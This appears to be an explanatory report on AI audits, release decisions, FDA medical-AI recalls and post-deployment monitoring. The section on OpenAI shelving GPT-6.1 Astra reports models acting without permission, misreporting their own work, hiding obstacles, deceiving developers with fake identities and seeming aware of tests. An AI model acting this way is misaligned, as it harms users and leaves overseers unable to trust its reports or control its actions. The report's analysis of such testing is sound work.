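An organisation that builds an AI system can have its own staff examine it before release, even where no rule requires anyone to approve it. Raji and colleagues divide such an examination into five stages, which they illustrate with an invented consulting firm that has two clients. One wants software that detects smiles to trigger the camera in a photo booth. The other wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

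### The five stages

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the system's purpose, its likely effects and the principles it should meet | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who made which decisions, interview them and start a list of possible failures | Map of the people involved, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records | Checklist of required documents, descriptions of the model and its data |
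| Testing | Try to make the system fail, then rank the risks | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs | Repair plan, development history, summary report |

During scoping, the auditors ask whom the system will affect and how severely, but they hardly examine the system itself. The smile detector seems to risk little beyond annoyed customers, whereas a mistake by the abuse tool could leave a child in danger or break up a family. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in this review, because developers often can't see their own assumptions.

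The smile detector looks less harmless after mapping, because it could fail people with autism, or people from cultures with different customs about smiling in photographs, and so exclude them from using the booth. The interviews also help auditors notice value judgements that look like technical choices. For example, a developer of the abuse tool has to decide whether missing an abused child is worse than investigating an innocent family, and by how much.

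During artifact collection, the auditors check that the product team has written a model card, which describes a model's intended uses and how well it works for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes where a dataset came from. In the dataset used for the smile detector, about 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, which is a good reason to test the detector on older faces.

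The auditors use the list of possible failures to choose their tests. For the abuse tool, they might invent a range of family profiles and see whether the scores depend on race or poverty. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low based on how likely the failure is and how bad it would be.

In the reflection stage, the firm might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, switch the automatic trigger off by default and then release it. It might delay or cancel the abuse tool.

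This is the main point at which an audit can stop a release. Auditors can also delay a release earlier, since their review should not begin until the documents on the checklist exist. But Raji and colleagues give the auditors no veto. Managers can use the repair plan to "better inform deployment decisions", but they still make those decisions. An organisation that completes all five stages therefore has no release gate unless it also settles who can refuse a release and on what grounds. Raji and colleagues ask how close the error rates for different groups should be without giving a number, but they suggest that the field could develop limits like those in safety engineering.

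Both clients are imaginary, so the paper explains how to run an audit without offering evidence that audits work.

### Putting the case for release in writing

A director who receives audit documents still has to decide whether they justify a release. An assurance case, the structured argument that Porter and her co-authors borrowed from safety engineers, can make that decision easier. Suppose the benefits office from the earlier example has retrained its ranking tool and wants to show that the tool meets the director's limit.

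- **Claim:** The tool flags single parents' sound claims no more than 1.5 times as often as other people's.
- **Argument:** A random sample of last year's claims resembles the claims the tool will rank next year, so the tool should treat both in much the same way.
- **Evidence:** In a random sample of 1,000 claims, the tool flagged 17 of the 190 sound claims from single parents (8.9%) and 53 of the other 760 (7.0%), a ratio of 1.28.

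This looks like a pass, but 17 flagged claims is a small number to rely on. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is

exp(ln 1.28 ± 1.96 × √(1/17 − 1/190 + 1/53 − 1/760)) ≈ 0.76 to 2.16.

The true ratio could therefore be 2, well above the limit. If the measured ratio stayed the same, the office would need about 11,000 claims to bring the top of the interval below 1.5, which is more than it receives in a year. The director can still approve the tool, but only on the weaker claim that the ratio is probably below 1.5.

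A critic could also dispute the argument without disputing the evidence, for instance by pointing out that a benefit rule changed in January. The main danger of an assurance case is that its writers usually want the system released, so they may look harder for evidence that supports the claim than for evidence against it.

### Audits in working organisations

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) reports a 12-month study of the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an audit of its AI against ethical principles. The main difficulties were ordinary ones for a large company. AstraZeneca needed common standards for its decentralised teams, and it had to decide what the audit would cover, explain it to staff and get them to change how they worked. Measuring the actual outcomes was also difficult.

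Raji and colleagues' procedure begins after an organisation has dealt with some of these problems. For example, it doesn't specify how to choose which systems to audit. The AstraZeneca study is useful because it describes that earlier work, and it is good first-level evidence that a large company can carry out an ethics audit. It doesn't establish that any of AstraZeneca's systems became safer or fairer. Even if it had shown an improvement, it would have been hard to attribute that to the audit with only one company and no comparison group.

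In the method that Kim and colleagues tested in 2026, outside assessors interview people in six roles, from the leaders who set an organisation's goals to the people the system affects, and collect the data, code and models. They then grade each part of the work on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with one grade for how the team worked and another for the results. They also grade the system as a whole, and one possible grade is that the organisation did not give them enough access. Including that grade is sensible, because otherwise a company could avoid a bad grade by withholding its records.

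For the first trial, the researchers interviewed four employees of a private firm about a tool for tagging business documents that the firm had already withdrawn. They learned that leaders had pushed for the project because they wanted to be seen doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that it was feasible. The team had not properly consulted the staff who were supposed to use the tool, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". For the second trial, the researchers interviewed seven people about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. One of its intended users wanted concrete information about the tool's effects but had no way to get it.

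Kim and colleagues argue that assurance at the start of the document-tagging project would have reduced the losses from its failure. That is plausible, but the researchers already knew the project had failed, and problems are easier to see in hindsight. A stricter test would be to grade many projects at the start and check whether those with low grades failed more often.

The trials also covered only part of the method. The researchers collected no model results, training data or documentation, although the method is supposed to grade outcomes as well as process. They didn't interview anyone who needed housing, and one of the tool's users doubted that those people would understand the questions. The researchers also didn't track whether either of the two organisations acted on the advice.

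The six outside experts mostly approved of the method, but they judged it from a ten-minute presentation, and the researchers found them through professional contacts and referrals. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance, sponsors the university centre that funded part of the research. This funding link doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is another reason for an independent test.

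### Amsterdam drops its welfare model

Amsterdam tried its Smart Check model on real applications for social assistance and then abandoned it. The joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw describes in unusual detail how this happened.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It left gender, nationality and age out of the 15 data points, and it chose a type of model that lets people see how much each data point contributes to a score. It also took advice from academics and the consulting firm Deloitte.

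Although the model did not use nationality, in early tests it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The developers reweighted some of the old cases in the training data, and the gap shrank. The city also consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council objected to the project, but the city went ahead with a pilot in 2023.

In the pilot, the model's bias reversed, and it wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. The city ended the project after spending roughly €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

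Smart Check is a good argument for checking at more than one stage, because the earlier tests had suggested that the developers had dealt with the bias. The pilot's results may have differed because the old files covered only people whom someone had chosen to investigate, while the pilot involved new applicants. Correcting errors for one group can also move them to another.

A short pilot can easily miss a tool's modest advantage over caseworkers. Suppose the benefits office tries its tool on 1,000 claims. The tool and the caseworkers each choose 100 claims to investigate, and the tool finds 26 errors while the caseworkers find 20. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time, so the office couldn't conclude that the tool was better. But if the gap is real, over a year of 10,000 claims the tool would find 60 more errors, and 60 fewer people would needlessly lose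 six weeks of payments. A small sample can also hide a bias or suggest one that doesn't exist.

Dropping Smart Check still made sense. The city had wanted it because it might be fairer or more accurate than caseworkers, and the pilot had not shown that it was either. The cancellation is clear third-level evidence because the city changed its mind after a test, despite having invested money and reputation in the system.

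Dropping the model spared women needless investigations only if caseworkers are less biased against them than the model was. The pilot also seems to have influenced the decision more than benefit recipients did, although they had objected before the model processed any live applications.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's release decision affected many more people, and the company appears to have made it alone. It had planned to launch a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not go ahead with the launch.

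*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes the test results. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than the previous model on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

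Each fault makes the other worse. For example, an AI agent asked to tidy a folder might also delete files from a shared drive. If it reported this, the user could restore the files, but a dishonest agent might report only that the folder is tidy. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

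The decision is less likely to have been a publicity stunt because OpenAI confirmed it a day before its annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) expected some people to dismiss the announcement as hype, but noted that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. This is strong third-level evidence because a company found a fault before release and gave up something valuable as a result.

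Most news outlets wrote that OpenAI had cancelled or scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. Both descriptions are defensible. The model did not come out in October, but OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model, and 50 days after the announcement it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next release.

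The replacement was only partly better on the two faults. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, though extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced this. Because these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, they don't show how much OpenAI improved on the model it had shelved. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, according to the system card, which makes a good test result less reassuring.

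### How much harm did the decision avoid?

Shelving a model changes which model people use, and the benefit depends on the difference between the two. A rough formula is

harm avoided ≈ number of tasks × (incident rate of the shelved model − incident rate of the model people used instead) × average harm per incident.

Suppose people would have given GPT-6.1 Astra 10 million tasks in those 50 days, and it would have overstepped its instructions in 3 tasks per 1,000, compared with 2 per 1,000 for the older model. Shelving it would then have prevented 10,000 incidents. The benefit would have been modest if nearly all of them were unwanted edits to a file, but it could have been large if a few involved leaked medical records. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would be hard to obtain because OpenAI would have to estimate how a model would have behaved with customers who never used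 it.

Using the older model, GPT-6 Astra, instead of waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra also carried some risk. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets without permission, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Jackson reports that it created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

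A release gate also does not control how a model is used inside the company. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had accessed American and Australian government websites in ways it had not intended. IANS cautions that the reports do not establish that GPT-6.1 Astra was involved, but such incidents can happen before any release. Jain seems to accept this point. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes her as wanting development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or in users' hands. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had listed securing research environments among the company's plans.

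### Auditors who work for the company

Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and they warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. An auditor who recommends delaying a product may disappoint the people who decide on her promotion. Boeing engineers who approved design changes on the regulator's behalf were in a similar position.

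Competition adds to the pressure. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but shouldn't have been the one to make it, because every AI company gains from having the best model on the market, and those behind have the most to gain from ignoring safety concerns. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. A government reviewer would have less to lose from a delay but would need access to the model and enough expertise to run or check the tests. The regulator's limited knowledge of MCAS on the 737 MAX shows the danger of reviewing a system without that access and expertise.

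The company also sets much of the standard a model must meet. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company uses a separate document, its Preparedness Framework, to define its approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. A company can change rules like these because it wrote them. If it published the limits before testing, outsiders could see whether a model had passed or the company had changed the limits.

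One refusal to release a model doesn't show how strict a company usually is. Zeff calls it rare for a major AI developer to drop a release over safety. That could mean most models are good enough, or that most companies release models with similar faults. Outsiders would need the results for models that narrowly passed, as well as for the one that failed, to tell which is true. Companies that want credit for their release gates should publish both sets of results.

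### The cost of refusing a sound system

A strict release gate will sometimes block a system that would have done more good than harm. This mistake is easier to overlook than a harmful release, because the people the system would have helped may never learn that it existed and so can't complain.

The benefits office faces this problem whenever it tests its tool on a sample. An acceptable version of the tool would flag 9% of single parents' valid claims and 7% of other people's, a ratio of about 1.3, which is within the limit of 1.5. A bad version would flag 14% and 7%, a ratio of 2. The office doesn't know which version it has, so it measures the ratio in a random sample and rejects the tool if the result is too high.

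| Size of sample | Refuse if the measured ratio is above | Chance of blocking the acceptable tool | Chance of approving the bad tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 claims | 1.5 | 28% | 10% |
| 1,000 claims | 1.2 | 60% | 1% |
| 4,000 claims | 1.5 | 12% | 0.5% |

With 1,000 claims, a stricter rule protects single parents from nearly all bad tools, but it also blocks the acceptable tool more often than not. If caseworkers wrongly freeze more payments than the acceptable tool would, each year of delay hurts some claimants. The office loses little by being strict if caseworkers do about as well as the tool. Amsterdam was roughly in this position.

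The larger sample reduces both kinds of mistake, so an office with the staff time to check 4,000 claims should usually do so before debating the limit. It would have to check them without freezing anyone's payments. Otherwise the test would cut off about 3,800 people with sound claims, roughly five times as many as the tool would in a year.

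## Testing medical AI before sale and what happened afterwards

Outsiders rarely learn enough about release decisions to judge whether testing a system before release protects anyone, but American medical AI is a partial exception. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, publishes a list of the AI devices it has allowed on the market, summaries of the evidence behind them, and a database of recalls. Some companies tested their devices clinically before sale and others did not, so researchers can compare what happened to the two groups afterwards.

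Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. Companies reported a clinical performance study for 505 (56%) and stated that they had not done one for 218 (24%). For the other 180 (20%), it was unclear from the documents whether a study had been done.

Of the 505 reported studies, 193 were retrospective, 53 were prospective (including 12 randomised trials), and 259 had no stated design. For a tool that flags possible brain bleeds on scans, a retrospective study might run it on 500 old scans with known diagnoses. A prospective study would run it on scans from the next 500 patients to arrive, including any with blurred scans or unusual injuries.

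### The 510(k) route

Nearly all of these devices (877 of 903) reached the market through the US 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the comparison covers intended use, technology and performance testing, and that the route is meant for moderate-risk devices. The route does not require companies to test a device prospectively on people. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which does require clinical evidence, but only two of the 903 received it.

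The route saves time and money when a new device differs little from a well-understood old one, but small declines can add up. If each new bleed detector caught 98% as many bleeds as the one before, each might pass as equivalent, but the fifth would catch only about 90% as many as the original. Windecker and colleagues also point out that a device can serve as the basis for comparison even after its maker has voluntarily recalled it.

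### What a recall measures

A recall means that a company either takes back or corrects a product that breaks the FDA's rules, according to the legal definition in Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. Companies start nearly all recalls themselves, and although the FDA can order one, it has rarely needed to. The FDA grades each recall by risk, with Class I the most serious.

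A recall is evidence that someone found a fault and the company responded. The number of recalls is a poor measure of harm, because a recall over a misleading label counts the same as one over missed cancers. A recall also does not establish that the company has fixed every device.

### Sixty recalled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some repeatedly, for a total of 182 recall events. A single recall covering three devices counted as three events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events, and 108 events were still unresolved when the study ended.

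Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance, which the researchers put at about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. As a share of all devices, about 3.4% had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five. Many devices were too new to have had a late recall, which inflates the share of early ones. The five-year estimate allows for this, and about two-fifths of first recalls in that period still came in the first year.

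Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device since 2020. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a validated device has a 4% chance of a recall. Its odds are 0.04 / 0.96 ≈ 0.042, and multiplying by 2.8 gives 0.117. Converted back into a chance, that is

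0.117 / (1 + 0.117) ≈ 10%.

If companies recalled 4 in every 100 validated devices, they would recall about 10 in every 100 similar devices without validation. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of 6 to 16 in every 100.

Tinglong Dai, who led the study, told MedTech Dive that the lack of clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". This causal claim goes further than the paper, which reports an association. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers, a statement that does not dispute them.

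### A second study finds a weaker link

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 903 devices that Windecker's team had catalogued. Companies had recalled 43 of them by August 2024. The raw recall rates were 2.6% for devices with a clinical study, 7.8% for those without one and 7.2% for those whose documents left it unclear. These figures look much like Lee's result.

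Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers took more than 30 other factors into account. They report a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly recalls occur in two groups. For devices with missing information about a clinical study it was 1.39, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. With the same 4% baseline as before, the chance of a recall becomes

1 − 0.96^1.39 ≈ 5.5%.

The interval runs from about 3% to 13%, so it includes the possibility of no effect. For devices that definitely had no study, the model's estimates imply a ratio of about 1.3. A typical AI-equipped radiology machine would have a 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one.

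Ren and colleagues still describe missing information as one of the most significant factors in their model. They counted a factor as raising the risk if there was at least an 80% probability that its hazard ratio was above 1. This rule is lenient because it allows up to a one-in-five chance that the factor has no effect or lowers the risk. With so many factors tested, a few would probably meet it by chance.

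| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Recalled devices | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Devices of concern | No reported validation | Unclear whether there was a clinical study |
| Outcome | Any recall | Time until recall |
| Adjusted for hardware | No | Yes |
| Result | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) |
| A 4% chance becomes | 10% (6% to 16%) | 5.5% (3% to 13%) |

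The two results are compatible, since 2.8 lies well inside Ren's interval, but they do not independently confirm each other because both teams started from the same FDA list. Lee's study covers three more months and 47 more devices. That seems too few to account for 17 more recalled devices, so the teams probably matched recalls to devices differently.

Ren's method may explain part of the drop from 2.8 to 1.39. The model pulls weak associations towards zero to avoid treating noise as a finding. It also adjusts for reports of malfunctions and other problems. If poor testing leads to malfunctions, which lead to reports and then to a recall, comparing only devices with similar reports would hide much of the harm that poor testing does. Ren's estimate could therefore be too low, while Lee's could be too high because it leaves out hardware.

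### Why neither study shows that testing prevents recalls

In Ren's data, companies recalled 12.1% of the devices that combine software with a machine, but only 2.1% of those that are software alone. A scanner with built-in AI can overheat or have a faulty cable, which can't happen to a program that only reads scans. Of Lee's 182 recall events, 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, and a study of diagnostic accuracy would probably have missed most of those.

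An example shows how much this could distort the comparison. Suppose clinical studies have no effect on recalls, but 60% of the untested devices include hardware, compared with 10% of the tested ones. With Ren's recall rates, the two groups would come out as follows:

- untested: 0.6 × 12.1% + 0.4 × 2.1% ≈ 8.1%
- tested: 0.1 × 12.1% + 0.9 × 2.1% ≈ 3.1%

That nearly matches the gap in the raw figures, even though testing had no effect in this example. The 60% and 10% are invented, and the real mix may be less lopsided.

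The stated causes of recalls don't show whether clinical testing before sale would have prevented them. Chen and colleagues looked at 162 recalls of AI devices and found that companies blamed software design for 42% of them, compared with 7% of recalls of 510(k) devices in general. A clinical study might catch some of these faults, such as an algorithm that misreads scans of children, but it could easily miss a program that crashes once a month. Manufacturers also supplied most of the stated causes, and they were still investigating 23% of the recalls.

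Company size is another problem. Publicly listed companies made 53.2% of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls and 98.7% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but their devices may also have more users. A fault that appears once in 10,000 uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in a given year at a clinic that uses the device 100 times a year. If hospitals use the device a million times, the fault will appear about 100 times, and someone will probably complain. Lee's adjustment for the type of company only partly accounts for this, because sales also vary widely among listed companies.

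Reporting habits also affect which companies are found to have faulty devices. Ren and colleagues searched an American database of problem reports and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. They found no matching report or notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Companies had recalled half of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, but this doesn't make the reports a good early warning, because a European notice may describe the same repair as the American recall.

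Better monitoring can increase the number of recalls while reducing harm. Suppose two companies sell identical bleed detectors, each of which misses five bleeds a month on a new type of scanner. One company compares the tool's output with patients' final diagnoses, finds the fault after two months and recalls the product, by which time it has missed 10 bleeds. The other company never checks, so its detector misses 60 bleeds in a year and is not recalled. If companies that run clinical studies also monitor their products more carefully, recall figures will understate the value of the studies.

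Recall rates also depend on how dangerous a device is. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reports that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over about a decade had serious recalls. These devices face much stricter review than most AI devices, but that doesn't mean strict review caused the recalls. A fault in an implant is more likely to injure someone than a fault in a program that measures images, so the implant's maker has more reason to recall it.

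A fairer test would count mistakes directly, such as missed bleeds per 1,000 patients. It would compare software products whose makers had to run a clinical study with similar products whose makers did not. Assigning the requirement at random would be even better, though companies would probably object.

### Three devices with evidence about patients' health

Recall studies cannot show whether patients fared better, and very few researchers have tested that. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI medical device on the market by December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness, while 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for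 patients' health.

The count is probably too low. It covers registered trials found through links in the FDA's summaries, so it could have missed trials that began after clearance. Some devices also don't need a trial that counts deaths. For a program that sharpens an image, evidence that doctors read the image more accurately might reasonably be enough. Still, with three trials among 1,357 devices, fourth-level evidence is very scarce in a field with unusually good public records.

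### Changes at the FDA

Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA require prospective testing, or issue clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. Dai suggested a five-year limit. The FDA has adopted neither proposal for AI devices in general, and its recent decisions have been mixed.

In January 2026 the FDA narrowed the range of decision-support software and wellness products it oversees (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*). On the same day it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Akin Gump, 2026, *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*). Products outside the FDA's oversight are unlikely to appear in its recall database, so recalls could fall even if mistakes became more common.

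In April the FDA rejected a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Manufacturers would have assessed the risks themselves and relied on their own plans for monitoring after sale. Carey gives the agency's reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Over several years, the FDA had put every submission for one type of detection software on hold, in each case partly because of weak test methods or results. Many of the manufacturers had already won clearance for similar products.

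This is useful second-level evidence that review before sale finds problems, even on the lighter route. However, the FDA was defending its own procedure, and some of the holds may have led only to better paperwork. The FDA's other main argument was that doctors can't be relied on to notice the software's mistakes. In breast screening, for example, a doctor may need to order a biopsy to find out whether a flagged spot is cancer. Relying on monitoring would mean discovering a false alarm only after the patient had the biopsy.

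The FDA has also made it easier to change a device after sale. A company can describe planned changes in its original application and then make them without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. A clinical study from before the launch may therefore describe a version that hospitals no longer use. Draft guidance from January 2025 covers the whole life of an AI device, including monitoring, and MedTech Dive reported that the head of the FDA's device centre planned to finalise it.

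Generative AI, which produces text or images, may face a stricter test. An FDA discussion paper, open for comment until 19 October 2026, outlined an approach modelled loosely on how doctors train and qualify. A device would first take benchmark tests and then undergo "clinical confirmation" before reaching patients, with monitoring afterwards in proportion to the risk. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device as of June 2026, so it could still set the requirements before the first products went on sale.

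## Monitoring after deployment

Monitoring is supposed to catch faults that testing missed and faults that arise only once people use a system. In health care, few developers seem to plan for it. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites Dolin and colleagues' finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models included plans for monitoring after release. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, most clinical AI tools in use never get a systematic second evaluation, because hospitals rarely have the money for one and regulators require one even less often.

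A working plan has five steps:

1. Choose what to measure.
2. Find out what the right answers were.
3. Set a threshold at which the result counts as a problem.
4. Alert a named person who has the power to act.
5. Correct the system or withdraw it.

### Finding out what the right answers were

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes six kinds of monitoring, taken from a report by the American standards agency NIST. The benefits office could monitor whether its ranking tool still finds errors, whether the tool's data arrive complete and on time, whether investigators trust the tool too much, whether claimants have learned to game it, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects the city's poorer districts. Few offices have the staff to do all of this well. This one should probably start by monitoring for the harm it most wants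 to avoid, which is freezing payments on sound claims.

The office then needs to know which claims were sound. It learns this only for the 1,000 claims it investigates, so it can easily count false alarms, but the tool can miss a new kind of error among the other 9,000 without appearing to get worse. To detect such errors, the office would have to check some of those other claims at random.

As Vadlamani and colleagues point out, the right answers may also come late or not at all. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. In the meantime, a team can watch for changes in the data going into the system. If claims for one benefit suddenly double, the team has a reason to look closer, although the increase doesn't prove that the tool is making more mistakes.

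Medicine has an additional problem because clinicians act on a prediction to stop it from coming true. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without extra care, and nurses prevent 25 of those cases. The records will then show that only 15 patients deteriorated, so the tool will seem to have been wrong about 85 patients instead of 60. Better nursing makes the tool look less accurate, and a hospital could switch off a tool that was working. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) approaches this problem with causal inference, a set of statistical methods for estimating what would have happened without the treatment. The benefits office doesn't have this problem, because investigating a claim doesn't change whether it contained an error.

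### How long it takes to notice a change

Suppose a system had an error rate of 2% at launch and its team wants to know whether the rate has risen to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs this many checked cases from each period:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800.

A team that checks 100 cases a week will need 38 weeks, or about nine months, to collect the second set. If the system handles 2,000 cases a week, it will have made about 760 extra mistakes by then. Larger changes are much quicker to find. Detecting a rise from 2% to 6% takes about 370 cases per period, which the team can check in less than four weeks.

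A fault that affects only one group takes longer to detect. Single parents file 21% of the benefits office's claims, so a random sample of 100 claims a week would include about 21 of theirs, and the office would need about three and a half years to sample 3,800. Drawing half of each week's sample from single parents would shorten this to about a year and a half, which is still slow, at no extra cost.

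Teams can also check results as they come in instead of waiting for the full sample. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* suggests testing a medical model after every new case or at set intervals. However, testing more often produces more false alarms. If a team ran a separate test on each week's cases for 38 weeks, and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team would have an 86% chance of at least one.

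The benefits office acts only when the gap between groups exceeds the limit two months in a row. This simple rule reduces false alarms, but it also delays the response to a real fault. If chance alone pushes a sound tool over the limit in 10% of months, acting on a single bad month would give the office a 72% chance of a false alarm within a year. Waiting for two in a row cuts that chance to 10%. If a faulty tool exceeds the limit in 60% of months, the office will act after an average of 1.7 months under the one-month rule and 4.4 months under the two-month rule.

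The team should choose the threshold before seeing the results. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan that calls for a review every quarter, and a new validation if the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10% or the model's AUC falls below 0.72. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

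The plan should also specify what happens while the team investigates an alarm. At the benefits office, the alarm could go to the director, and staff could go back to choosing claims by hand if she hasn't decided within a week. Without a default like this, a faulty tool could keep running just because nobody read an email.

### A sepsis model that missed most cases

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. But researchers who tested the model on about 38,500 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals measured an AUC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate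 than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of them had sepsis. It still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

The researchers attribute the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to the second step of the loop, finding out the right answers. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted it as starting when a clinician intervened. An alert could therefore count as correct even if it was triggered by a doctor's order for antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

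Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would also miss more patients with sepsis, and it was already missing two-thirds of them.

Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites independent tests of the original model with AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's other prediction tools also did worse in independent tests than the company had reported. A hospital can't assume that a developer's figures will hold for its patients.

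### What changed after the criticism

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It trained this version on each hospital's own data, using a standard clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions at four health systems, including Michigan's. After each system switched, the new version triggered the alerts while the old one kept scoring the same patients in the background. Across 227,091 hospital visits, the new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

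This comparison may make the new version look slightly better than it is. The researchers counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a clinician to order them. Acting on a prediction could therefore make it look right, whereas in the example of the nurses it made a correct prediction look wrong. The recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

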